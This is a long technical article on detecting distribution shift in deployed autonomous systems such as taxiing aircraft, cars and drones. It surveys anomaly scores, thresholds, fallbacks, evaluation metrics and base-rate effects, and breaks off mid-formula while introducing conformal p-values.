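# Anomaly detection for distribution shift in deployed autonomous systems

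## What distribution shift is and what a monitor has to catch

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data the system receives in use. Self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots face it because they rely on learned models, and nobody can collect training data for every road, season and fault. These models are usually neural networks that estimate where things are from camera or lidar readings. A common safeguard is anomaly detection, in which a monitor running beside the system compares incoming data with a reference from normal operation and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. The vehicle can then slow down, stop or call a person. The field draws on statistics, machine learning and the older engineering discipline of fault tolerance, so its terminology is inconsistent.

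### From a bad picture to a bad turn

An aircraft that taxis by camera is a simple example of distribution shift. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, trained a network on 40,000 labelled images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all from clear mornings. The network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle in degrees between its heading and the centreline, and a controller steers using those two estimates. In 20 simulated runs, the sky was clear at first and the estimates were accurate enough to steer by. Rain started at 20 seconds, the estimates degraded immediately, and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway.

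The steering logic worked as designed throughout. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied a similar system, in which a network estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from camera images. The controller sets the turn rate to tan(−0.74p − 0.44θ), where p is the estimated distance from the centreline and θ is the estimated heading error. If the aircraft is well off to one side but the network estimates both values as near zero, the controller barely turns it, and it keeps moving at 5 metres a second. When the aircraft is near the runway edge and facing outwards, the camera captures less of the runway and the network's errors grow. Because the system's actions change the inputs it receives next, one error can lead to larger ones. In simulation at 21:00, the aircraft started near the left edge and ran off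 the runway because the centreline was too dim for the network to detect. From the same starting point in the morning, it taxied without trouble.

A delivery drone or a car has more stages: perception, prediction of what others will do, planning, then low-level control. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner treats that stretch of road as empty. How much an error matters depends on where it occurs. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drone that is less likely to crash if it fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed than if it fails to detect a nearby tree.

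Changes in weather and light still affect newer detectors. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared vehicle detection in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness. Rain reduced the number of vehicles detected, and detection was least stable at night.

### How a distribution can move

The training data come from a joint distribution p(x, y), where x is the input and y is the answer the model should give. This distribution factors as p(y|x)p(x) or as p(x|y)p(y), and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

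In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. The textbook case is a drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. The images look different, but a person in the dark should still be classified as a person. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, trace such shifts to blurred cameras, more rain or fog than the designers planned for, training sets that lack scenes too dangerous or costly to collect, and reuse in a new setting, such as importing a car designed for American roads into Britain.

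A covariate shift does not always cause errors. Weimer (2019), in *Dataset Shifts in Autonomous Systems*, a university lecture, gives a toy example with a car's accelerometer. In the training data, normal readings lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and anomalous ones between 1.9 and 2.1, and the classifier puts its cut-off at 1. If the anomalous readings later move up to between 2.4 and 2.6, the classifier still labels every reading correctly. If they move down to 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, it misclassifies two of the three. Weimer concludes that detecting a shift has nothing to do with how well the classifier performs. That is logically correct, but in practice accuracy tends to fall as inputs move away from the training data, which is why the distance is worth measuring.

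In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. For example, if a pedestrian detector is deployed in a country with more people on the streets, pedestrians become more common but look much the same. This matters when the model's predictions depend on how rare pedestrians were in its training data. Hodge and colleagues also count the appearance of an entirely new class of object as label shift.

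Concept shift means that p(y|x) changes, even if p(x) stays the same. Suppose a drone's flight controller relies on a learned model that predicts motion (y) from the current state and motor command (x). As the actuators wear out, the same command produces a different motion, and the model's predictions become dangerously wrong. A flat tyre similarly changes how a car responds to commands. Weimer notes that nobody can detect a pure concept shift without labels for the new data, because the inputs look the same. A motion model gets something like labels a moment later, when the drone can measure how it actually moved and compare that with the prediction. A camera-based detector usually has no such check. If it misses a cyclist, there may be no other source on board to supply the right answer.

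### The design domain and the gaps inside it

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as places, weather, speeds and times of day, under which the designers intend a system to operate safely. The term comes from automotive safety. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), the European aviation regulator EASA has adapted it to mean the conditions for which a particular learned component is designed. Some of these conditions, such as position or wind speed, are easy to check at runtime. Others are harder to check because they are hard to specify. Engineers often use learned models because they cannot write down the full range of inputs, so the boundary in the specification may not match the boundary that matters for the network.

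Hodge and colleagues draw nested regions. The outermost, W, is everything the system could encounter. Inside it is C, the operational design domain (ODD), and inside C is M, the part of the domain that the learned model covers. M has holes, labelled B. Their example is a traffic-sign recogniser for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside C. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images lies inside C but outside M. The holes are signs that had adequate training images but that the model still failed to learn, because the developers tuned training for the best overall score rather than for accuracy on each sign.

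The remedies differ. A check on the car's position can reveal that it has left Europe, and more data can fill the gap around the rare sign. But when the model has learned a sign badly despite good coverage in the training data, the input looks ordinary, and a monitor that measures only unfamiliarity cannot detect the problem. Hodge and colleagues still count such inputs as out-of-distribution with respect to the model. In the narrower usage, in-distribution (ID) means drawn from the distribution of the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) means not drawn from it, so these inputs are ID even though the model gets them wrong.

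### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) call an input out-of-model-scope if the model gets it wrong. If f is the model and Ω(x) is the true answer for input x, the model's scope is the set of inputs on which f(x) = Ω(x). Retraining the model or changing its architecture changes its scope, whereas the OOD label depends only on the task and the training data.

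The definition is also much clearer. Guérin and colleagues brightened test photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9% as the brightening increased. There is no principled way to decide at which step the pictures became OOD, but whether the network labelled each one correctly is a matter of fact. It still recognised one cat at the strongest brightening, even though the input was unfamiliar, and it mislabelled an unaltered frog. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even training sets often contain examples that the finished model misclassifies.

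In Chakraborty and Bansal's study, the taxiing aircraft steered off the runway on an ordinary clear morning, from a starting point 110 metres along it, because the network misidentified a side stripe as the centreline. When they covered the stripe with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied correctly. It also taxied correctly at 21:00, when the stripe was too dark to cause that error. (*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes another case in which the aircraft did better at night, when lit centreline lights helped.) A monitor that raised an alarm at darkness would therefore have been right at the earlier starting point near the left edge, but at this one it would have raised a false alarm at night and missed the morning failure.

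Both kinds of mismatch cause problems. An alarm on an input that the model would have handled correctly takes the system out of service unnecessarily, and a wrong output that passes because the input looked familiar is a direct hazard. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should score monitors on the errors they catch, and their experiments on image datasets support their concern about scoring monitors in other ways. The argument is persuasive for evaluation, but it doesn't make errors easier to detect on the road, where nobody knows Ω(x), and the techniques for detecting unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs are largely the same. The harm from a wrong output also depends on the situation, since the same prediction error can be catastrophic for a fast drone beside a wall and harmless in an empty hallway.

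Usage of the term varies. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input "out-of-model-scope" when the network's internal representation of it lacks the features that the prediction normally depends on. Their absence may be a sign that the output is wrong, but it is not itself an output error.

### Score, threshold, alarm, fallback

Traditional safety monitors check rules that experts write in advance, such as a minimum distance or a maximum speed. This works when an instrument other than the neural network can measure the quantity. For a task like finding a runway in an image, there is often no good alternative to the network, and a safety engineer could not interpret a rule about the values of individual neurons. This is why some monitors instead learn from data what normal looks like.

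The monitor in the 2023 taxiing study has the usual parts: an anomaly score, a threshold and a fallback. The score comes from an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder was trained only on clear-morning images, so its reconstruction error is larger on images unlike them. The threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone set it using 100 recorded runs, some in bad weather, to catch estimates that were off by more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 metres in position. Engineers often have no examples of failure and must instead set the threshold on calibration data, which is normal data held back from training. After an alarm, the fallback brakes the aircraft to a stop, which doesn't require the camera. In more than 80% of the runs where the fallback triggered, the aircraft would otherwise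 have failed.

A fallback can itself be dangerous. For example, a drone that lands at every alarm could eventually land on a busy road. The controller in that study therefore plans two routes at every step, the intended one and an escape route that reaches a safe state without relying on the camera. It adjusts the intended route so that the escape stays possible.

### How to tell whether a monitor is any good

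At a given threshold, a monitor has a false-alarm rate, the share of normal inputs on which it raises an alarm, and a detection rate, the share of shifted or failing inputs on which it does. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random abnormal input above a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. *MarMot* (2023), a study of driving monitors, also reports precision, the share of alarms that are real.

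Developers can estimate a monitor's false-alarm rate from enough normal driving data, but to estimate its detection rate they need a representative sample of abnormal conditions. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that no such sample exists for conditions outside the system's intended scope. Developers can still rank detectors on the shifts they thought to collect, but they can't derive an absolute detection rate for future shifts from that ranking.

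Precision also depends on how common abnormal inputs are. Suppose a monitor checks one frame a second with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In an hour of normal driving, it makes 3,600 checks and raises 36 false alarms on average. Suppose also that 1 frame in 100,000 is shifted and that the monitor detects 95% of those. In 100,000 frames, or about 28 hours of driving, it raises on average 0.95 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 1,050 is real.

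In general, with detection rate d, false-alarm rate f and a share π of shifted inputs, the fraction of alarms that are real is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

Raising d to 100% barely helps, since only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real. A substantial improvement has to come from lowering the false-alarm rate, f. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000, or one false alarm every 29 hours.

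Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field still does not account for it. The problem is easy to miss because test sets contain so many failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which concerns software agents, 144 of 165 test runs had failed, and precision was 0.97 to 0.99. With a 10% false-alarm rate and a 63.2% detection rate, the same detector would have a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did, while its AUROC would stay the same.

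Counting single frames somewhat overstates the nuisance of false alarms, since consecutive frames are similar and one odd shadow can set off several alarms in a row. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) groups alarms into events for this reason. Even with this grouping, at one false-alarm event every two minutes, its RiskMonitor-G detected only 33.6% to 54.0% of collision episodes, depending on which of four planners it monitored. At one every 30 seconds, it detected 70.9% to 83.9%. The margins of error are wide because there were only 67 to 115 episodes per planner. The collisions were in the planners' proposed paths and occurred every 26 to 45 seconds, so rarity did not add to the difficulty.

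### A frame, a trip, a fleet

Whether an alarm is useful also depends on how long the system has to act on it. In their 2022 overview, Sinha and colleagues distinguish three timescales. The shortest is that of a single decision. Before the next command goes to the motors, the monitor has to determine whether the output for the current image can be trusted.

The episode, a whole flight or drive, comes next. Developers shuffle training images from many trips and kinds of weather, but a car on one trip may meet only one kind of weather, so its inputs are correlated and its errors can persist. Ten missed detections in a row may be unacceptable even if a single miss is tolerable. The robot can also cause the shift. If a drone gathers data while flying slowly and cautiously, then uses the resulting model to fly aggressively, other aircraft and people will react in ways the model never captured.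 The robot can also use its influence to its advantage by avoiding hard manoeuvres in conditions where it has little data.

The longest timescale is the retraining cycle, in which operators collect data from the fleet, improve the model and deploy it again. A small drone cannot store everything it records, and saving data only after accidents would yield very little, because accidents are rare even when components often make errors. Operators can use a monitor's scores to help decide what to keep. Where real examples are scarce, developers may try to create synthetic ones. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) fine-tunes daytime pedestrian detectors on synthetic night images, with and without some real ones, and compares them with detectors fine-tuned on a full set of real night images.

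Evidence on how well monitors work comes from mathematical proofs, experiments on labelled datasets, and trials in which an alarm changes what a vehicle does. Simulation studies of how often systems fail and incident records from robotaxi fleets provide further evidence by starting from the failures.

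## How a detector scores a single input

A camera frame contains millions of numbers, and a monitor has to reduce them to a single anomaly score. Before deployment, engineers fit a model to normal data, and at run time the monitor compares each new input with that model. Many papers instead define a confidence score, which is higher for normal inputs. The scores below are all anomaly scores, so some formulas have the opposite sign from those in the original papers.

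Many of the methods compute their scores from values inside a neural network, usually a classifier. An image passes through a series of layers, and the second-to-last layer outputs the features, a list of numbers that summarises the image. The last layer converts the features into one number per class, the logits, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A detector can start from the pixels, the features, the logits or the probabilities. Later stages retain less information about the image, and scores computed from them depend more on how the network has processed it.

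### Density models

A density model estimates p(x), the probability density of normal data at the input x, and the anomaly score is −log p(x). An image has too many pixels for a simple formula, so Dario and colleagues, who monitor a network that finds runways in images, first reduce each image to four properties: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities with lower and upper limits, to each property and set a range that excludes the most extreme values, for example 1%. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if any property is outside its range. This takes almost no computation, and an engineer can see which property caused the alarm. But the monitor can miss an unfamiliar vehicle on the runway, because the vehicle may barely change any of the four properties. It also misses unusual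 combinations of ordinary values, because it checks each property separately.

Generative models can estimate the density of the whole image. PixelCNN++, for example, predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and the product of the predicted probabilities is the probability of the image. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses it as a detector, with the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of pixels as the score. Scoring an image with such a model takes a single pass through the network, although generating a new one is slow.

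A normalizing flow is a neural network that computes an invertible function g. Training adjusts g until it maps normal data onto a standard bell curve, whose density has a simple formula. The density of an input is then

p(x) = N(g(x); 0, I) · |det J(x)|,

where N(·; 0, I) is the density of the bell curve and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of g, whose determinant corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around x. For an arbitrary network, this determinant is expensive to compute. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, use a design called Real-NVP that avoids the problem. Each layer splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, leaves x₁ alone and replaces x₂ with x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁), where s and t are neural networks. The log of the determinant is then just the sum of the outputs of s.

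Density models need no labels and no access to the monitored network, but deep ones require engineers to train and run a second network. The score is meaningful only if abnormal inputs fall where the density is low. An abnormal input can have a high density, partly because a region of high density can be so small that normal data hardly ever fall in it.

### Reconstruction error

In an autoencoder, like the one in the taxiing monitor, an encoder E turns the image into a short code and a decoder D reconstructs the image from that code. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − D(E(x))‖² over normal images, and at run time the same error is the anomaly score. The reasoning is that a short code cannot represent every possible image, so the autoencoder must rely on regularities in the normal ones and will reconstruct images without those regularities poorly. As with a density model, training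 requires only unlabelled normal data, and the extra computation at run time is one pass through the second network. Dario and colleagues also mention detectors that identify outliers among the codes instead of using the reconstructed image.

A small example shows how the reasoning can fail. Suppose each input is two uncorrelated numbers with mean zero and variances of 4 and 0.25. A linear autoencoder whose code is a single number will keep the first and drop the second, because that gives the smallest average error. It rebuilds (0, 1.5) as (0, 0), a squared error of 2.25. But it rebuilds (100, 0) perfectly, although that point is 50 standard deviations from the mean. The autoencoder has learned the direction in which normal data varies most, but not how far the data usually extends in that direction.

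Deep autoencoders are more complicated, but they can also rebuild images unlike any in their training data, especially plain ones such as a blank wall, which may be easier to compress than a normal street. Small objects can go undetected for a different reason, which is that the error is averaged over the whole frame. An object 30 pixels square covers 0.045% of a frame of 1,000 by 2,000 pixels, so the average error hardly changes even if the autoencoder erases the object completely.

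### Distance in feature space

Instead of compressing the data, a detector can measure how far an input lies from the centre of the normal data. Ordinary Euclidean distance treats every direction alike, which is misleading if normal data vary a lot in some directions and little in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the normal data and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

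In the two-number example, μ is zero and Σ is diag(4, 0.25). The point (3, 0) has Mahalanobis distance √(9/4) = 1.5, and the point (0, 1.5) has √(2.25/0.25) = 3. Their Euclidean distances are in the opposite order, 3 and 1.5. The order changes because the Mahalanobis distance here divides each deviation by the standard deviation of its coordinate, which is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The point (100, 0), which the autoencoder rebuilt perfectly, has a Mahalanobis distance of 50.

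Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, apply this distance to the features of a trained classifier. They run the training images through the network, record the features f(x) from the second-to-last layer, and compute the mean μ_c for each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. At run time, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

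min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The classifier already computes f(x), and engineers can invert Σ in advance, so scoring an input adds little computation. The method needs class labels and access to an inner layer, but no retraining.

*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) justifies sharing one matrix on practical grounds, since each class usually has too few examples to estimate its own. With 512 features, a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same Σ, the term f(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f(x) is the same for every class and cancels when the classes are compared, which leaves a linear function of the features for each class. The last layer of a softmax classifier computes functions of the same form, so Lee and colleagues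 suggest that the classifier's features might be Gaussian.

The implication only holds in one direction, since features with other distributions can also lead to softmax probabilities. Lee and colleagues support the assumption by showing that assigning each image to the nearest class mean is about as accurate as using the softmax output. This is decent evidence that the classes form compact clusters, but weaker evidence about the edges of the clusters, which matter most for anomaly detection.

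"A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks" computes an input's distance to the nearest class at several layers of the network, because early layers keep details that later layers discard. It combines these distances using weights learned from validation samples. It also shifts each input slightly towards the nearest class before scoring it, to make normal and abnormal inputs easier to separate. Calculating the shift requires a gradient, and therefore an extra backward pass through the network for each image.

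Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these scores only measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. A network trained to tell cats from dogs has no reason to learn to tell either from an aeroplane, so an aeroplane's features may fall among those of the dogs. They also argue that only a few feature dimensions separate normal inputs from any particular kind of abnormal input. The other dimensions add noise to the distance, and engineers can't tell which to drop without examples of the abnormal data.

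### Confidence from the output layer

A classifier's own probabilities are the cheapest source of a score. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed using the probability of the predicted class. If z₁, …, z_K are the logits for K classes, the softmax probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and the anomaly score is −max p_k. There is nothing to fit and almost nothing to compute. The same paper warned that this probability is misleading as a measure of confidence, because networks often assign high probabilities to wrong answers. It can still be useful for ranking inputs if it tends to be lower on abnormal ones.

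The assumption is that an input is unfamiliar if the network's probabilities are spread over several classes. Li and colleagues argue that this confuses ambiguity with unfamiliarity. A normal photograph of a car and a bicycle may have two reasonable labels, so its probabilities are spread out even though nothing is unusual. An unfamiliar object that shares a few distinctive features with lorries can get a very high probability of being a lorry.

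The softmax function also discards information, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. For three classes with logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top probability is 7.39/11.11 = 0.665. The logits (10, 9, 8) give the same probabilities, because adding 8 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. A detector that uses probabilities therefore cannot distinguish these two inputs.

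Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, propose a score that keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T).

T is a setting called the temperature. With T = 1, the energy is minus the log of the softmax denominator, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out. The log-sum-exp values are 2.41 for (2, 1, 0) and 10.41 for (10, 9, 8), so the energies are −2.41 and −10.41. The input with the smaller logits has the higher energy and therefore the higher anomaly score. Liu and colleagues show how the two scores are related:

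log(max p_k) = E(x) + max z_k.

For the example, this gives −2.41 + 2 = −0.41 and −10.41 + 10 = −0.41, both the log of 0.665. Normal inputs tend to have lower energy but a higher top logit, so the two terms partly cancel in the softmax score. Liu and colleagues conclude that energy is better than the softmax score for detection.

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of normal inputs because a larger logit for the correct class reduces the loss. They also describe the energy as aligned with the density of the inputs. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) points out that converting an energy into a density requires a normalising constant. This constant is the same for every input, so omitting it does not change the ranking. A more serious problem is that the usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits. If class 1 is correct, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (10, 9, 8) give the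 same loss, so the loss does not directly determine the overall level of the logits, which the energy score relies on. Trained networks tend to produce large logits for familiar inputs, but engineers have to check that theirs do.

Both scores are designed for classifiers. The taxiing network outputs a distance and an angle, so it has no logits to use. Object detectors give a class score to each object they find, but if one misses a pedestrian, there may be no box to score. Dario and colleagues note that researchers have proposed very few anomaly detection methods for object detectors.

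### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed using ensembles to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a paper from outside robotics, describes the usual procedure. The networks have the same architecture and training data, but each starts from different random weights. At run time, every network processes the input. The average of their probabilities is the prediction, and the standard deviation measures how much the networks disagree.

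The average alone is not enough. Suppose that two networks each choose between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". If both output 0.5, the average is 0.5. If one outputs 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.4 instead of zero. Information theory gives a more general version of this distinction:

entropy of the average = average entropy + mutual information.

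Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose two networks sort the same image into one of two classes, and each outputs the probability of the first class. If both output 0.5, the entropy of their average prediction is 1 bit, and the average of their individual entropies is also 1 bit. Mutual information is the difference between these two quantities, so here it is zero, which suggests that the image itself is ambiguous. If the networks output 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy of their average prediction is still 1 bit, but the average of their individual entropies is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Mutual information is therefore the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the networks.

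The score relies on the training data making the networks produce similar outputs on familiar inputs while leaving them free to differ elsewhere. It also works for networks that output distances or angles, since numerical outputs can differ too. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Monte Carlo dropout needs less computation because it uses one network, running it several times with some of its neurons randomly switched off. Independently trained networks usually differ more from one another than these runs do, because they start with different weights and can end up with different solutions.

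The five networks can still make the same mistake, since they share an architecture and a training set. If every training image of a red octagon is a stop sign, all five may confidently label a red octagonal advertisement as one. Li and colleagues object more broadly that as the amount of normal training data grows, uncertainty about the right model shrinks and the networks stop disagreeing, even though abnormal inputs still occur. They illustrate this with a single linear layer on top of fixed features, where enough data determine the solution. The argument is weaker for a large network, because even unlimited normal data only determine its outputs on normal inputs. How much the networks differ on other inputs depends on their architecture and training, which are not designed to make them disagree.

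### Features from a large pretrained model

Feature distances depend on what the monitored network has learned, and a network trained only to find lanes or cars may discard the information that makes an input unusual. Keser and colleagues instead take features from vision foundation models, which are large networks already trained on very broad collections of images. They tested CLIP (trained to match images with captions), DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO. Their monitor runs the perception system's training images through one of these models and fits a distribution to the resulting features. At run time, it scores each new frame's features against that distribution.

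The simplest score in their study is based on cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. The monitor can average the similarity of a new frame to every training image, but the cost grows with the size of the training set. A cheaper version compares the frame only with the mean feature vector f̄:

cos(f, f̄) = f · f̄ / (‖f‖ ‖f̄‖).

If all the feature vectors have length 1, the two versions differ only by a constant factor and rank inputs identically, so the shortcut loses nothing. A single mean is a crude summary of varied driving data, however. Keser and colleagues also try a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal features, and a Gaussian mixture model, which represents the density as a weighted sum of K bell curves:

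p(f) = Σ_k π_k N(f; μ_k, Σ_k).

This resembles the Mahalanobis method, but the algorithm finds the clusters without class labels, and each cluster has its own covariance matrix. The normalizing flow is the most flexible of the options.

A separate model works even when engineers can't access the perception system's inner layers, which is often the case when they bought the system from a supplier. It also keeps working when the supplier changes the architecture, and it is less likely to share the perception system's blind spots. Hodge and colleagues call this kind of detector a "wrapper" and one that uses the model's own features a "filter". They note that a filter is more efficient because it runs only one algorithm, but its performance depends on the model's. A wrapper built on a foundation model requires the vehicle's computer to run a second large network.

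The wrapper uses no information about the perception system, so it gives a frame the same score whether the system handles that frame well or badly. If engineers retrain the perception system to cope with fog, the wrapper will keep raising alarms in fog until they update its reference data too. It will also miss errors on ordinary frames, such as the taxiing network's mistake with the side stripe.

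Dario and colleagues consider this separation a strength. They want monitors for unfamiliar data to use only the inputs, because an alarm based on the model's features or outputs could mean either that the input is unusual or that the model has misinterpreted it. Distinguishing the two is useful for diagnosing a problem afterwards. But a vehicle deciding whether to brake has more use for a warning that the output is wrong, whatever the cause, and looking inside the model helps to produce that warning.

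### Monitors that read inner activations

Activations, such as features, are the values that a network's neurons take for a given input. Dario and colleagues check them with a box monitor, which is among the simplest methods. They run the training images through the runway detector and, for each runway it finds, record a vector of activations from near the output. They keep only the vectors from correct detections and divide them into groups. For each group, the monitor stores the smallest and largest value of every coordinate, which together define a box. At run time, it raises an alarm if a new vector lies outside all the boxes.

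Because the boxes are built only from correct detections, the monitor compares each input with familiar inputs that the network got right, rather than with all familiar inputs. This makes it better suited to catching out-of-model-scope inputs. The check is also very fast because it only compares numbers. However, a box ignores how coordinates vary together. If two activations always rise and fall together in normal data, their values lie along a diagonal, leaving two corners of the box empty. An input that lands in one of those corners raises no alarm. Using more, smaller boxes reduces the empty space but may exclude some normal inputs.

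Other monitors combine activations with the scores above. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* describes one that clips unusually large activations before computing the logits, so a few extreme neurons cannot dominate the result. Another finds the main directions in which normal features vary and measures how much of a new feature vector lies outside them. This is the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder, applied to features instead of pixels. The detector turns this error into an extra "virtual" logit and compares it with the real ones.

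### Outlier exposure

None of these scores requires examples of abnormal data, which is useful when nobody knows what will go wrong. But engineers usually have some idea. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses that knowledge by training the network on examples of abnormal data as well as normal data. It can improve several of the scores above. For a classifier, the training objective is

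average over normal data of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)].

The first term is the usual loss, where y is the correct class. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, 1/K, so training pushes its outputs on the outliers x′ towards a uniform distribution. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Hendrycks and colleagues use 0.5 for images. They usually start from a trained classifier and fine-tune it briefly. At run time, the monitor computes the maximum softmax probability as before, with no extra computation.

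A density model can be trained with a loss that compares one normal image with one outlier. The loss reaches zero once the outlier's negative log-likelihood exceeds the normal image's by at least the number of pixels. Liu and colleagues use a version for the energy score that penalises normal inputs with energy above one limit and outliers with energy below another. This fixes the overall level of the logits, which the ordinary classification loss does not determine.

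The outliers don't have to match what the system will meet, but the choice matters. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to normal images, the network memorised the noise pattern. They recommend real and varied examples. Outliers fairly close to the normal data are often more useful, because if the two differ in some trivial way, the network can rely on that difference and learn nothing more general. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the method has trouble when normal data are highly diverse or the anomalies are subtle, and that random photographs teach little about manufacturing defects. Driving has both difficulties, since street scenes vary widely and the dangerous anomaly may be a small object on the road.

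A related approach adds a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues argue that this works only when the abnormal training examples resemble those the system encounters later, a condition they consider unrealistic for driving. They also point out that training a network to give uncertain predictions on a wide range of inputs, as outlier exposure does, can make it less accurate on shifted inputs it might otherwise have handled. For instance, if engineers use foggy streets as outliers, the car may detect fog reliably but recognise objects less accurately in it. If they have enough labelled images of fog, they would usually do better to include them in the ordinary training data. Outlier exposure makes more sense for inputs that belong to none of the classes, such as a kind of object the classifier was never meant to recognise.

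Every method needs calibration data to set a threshold or to convert scores into p-values. The table lists each method's other requirements and the kind of shift that the method is likely to miss.

| Method | Data needed for fitting | Access to the monitored model | Shift it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density model | Unlabelled normal inputs | None | Abnormal inputs that fall where the density is high |
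| Reconstruction error | Unlabelled normal inputs | None | Plain scenes that are easy to rebuild, and small objects |
| Mahalanobis distance | Normal inputs with class labels | Features | New objects whose features resemble those of a known class |
| Softmax probability or energy | None beyond the model's own training data | Probabilities or logits | New objects that the model confidently assigns to a known class |
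| Ensemble disagreement | The model's labelled training data | Ability to train several copies | Inputs on which all the networks make the same mistake |
| Features from a large pretrained model | Unlabelled normal inputs | None | Changes that matter to the monitored model but barely alter the pretrained features |
| Boxes around activations | Normal inputs, with labels to select correct outputs | Inner activations | Unusual combinations of values that are each within the normal range |
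| Outlier exposure | Normal data, labelled for a classifier, and examples of abnormal data | Ability to retrain the model or detector | Shifts unlike the chosen examples |

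## Tests on a stream of inputs and their false-alarm guarantees

A detector that scores one input at a time can miss a change that is small compared with the normal variation between frames. Suppose a drone's camera lens slowly collects dust. On clean frames the anomaly scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the dust raises the mean to 0.2. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false-alarm rate of 5% but a detection rate of only 7.4%, and the AUROC is 0.56, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. But the average of 1,000 independent scores has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so an average of 0.2 is more than six standard deviations above the clean mean.

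A monitor has to decide after every frame whether to raise an alarm, so it can't wait for 1,000 frames and test once. If it compares the running average with a 5% threshold each time, every comparison could raise a false alarm, and over a long enough run a false alarm is certain. Some statistical tests limit false alarms over a whole run, however often the monitor checks, but their guarantees depend on assumptions that video from a moving vehicle usually breaks.

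### Conformal p-values

Anomaly scores have no common scale, so a reconstruction error of 0.03 means little by itself. A conformal p-value replaces the score with its rank among the scores of the calibration data. For n calibration scores and a new score s,

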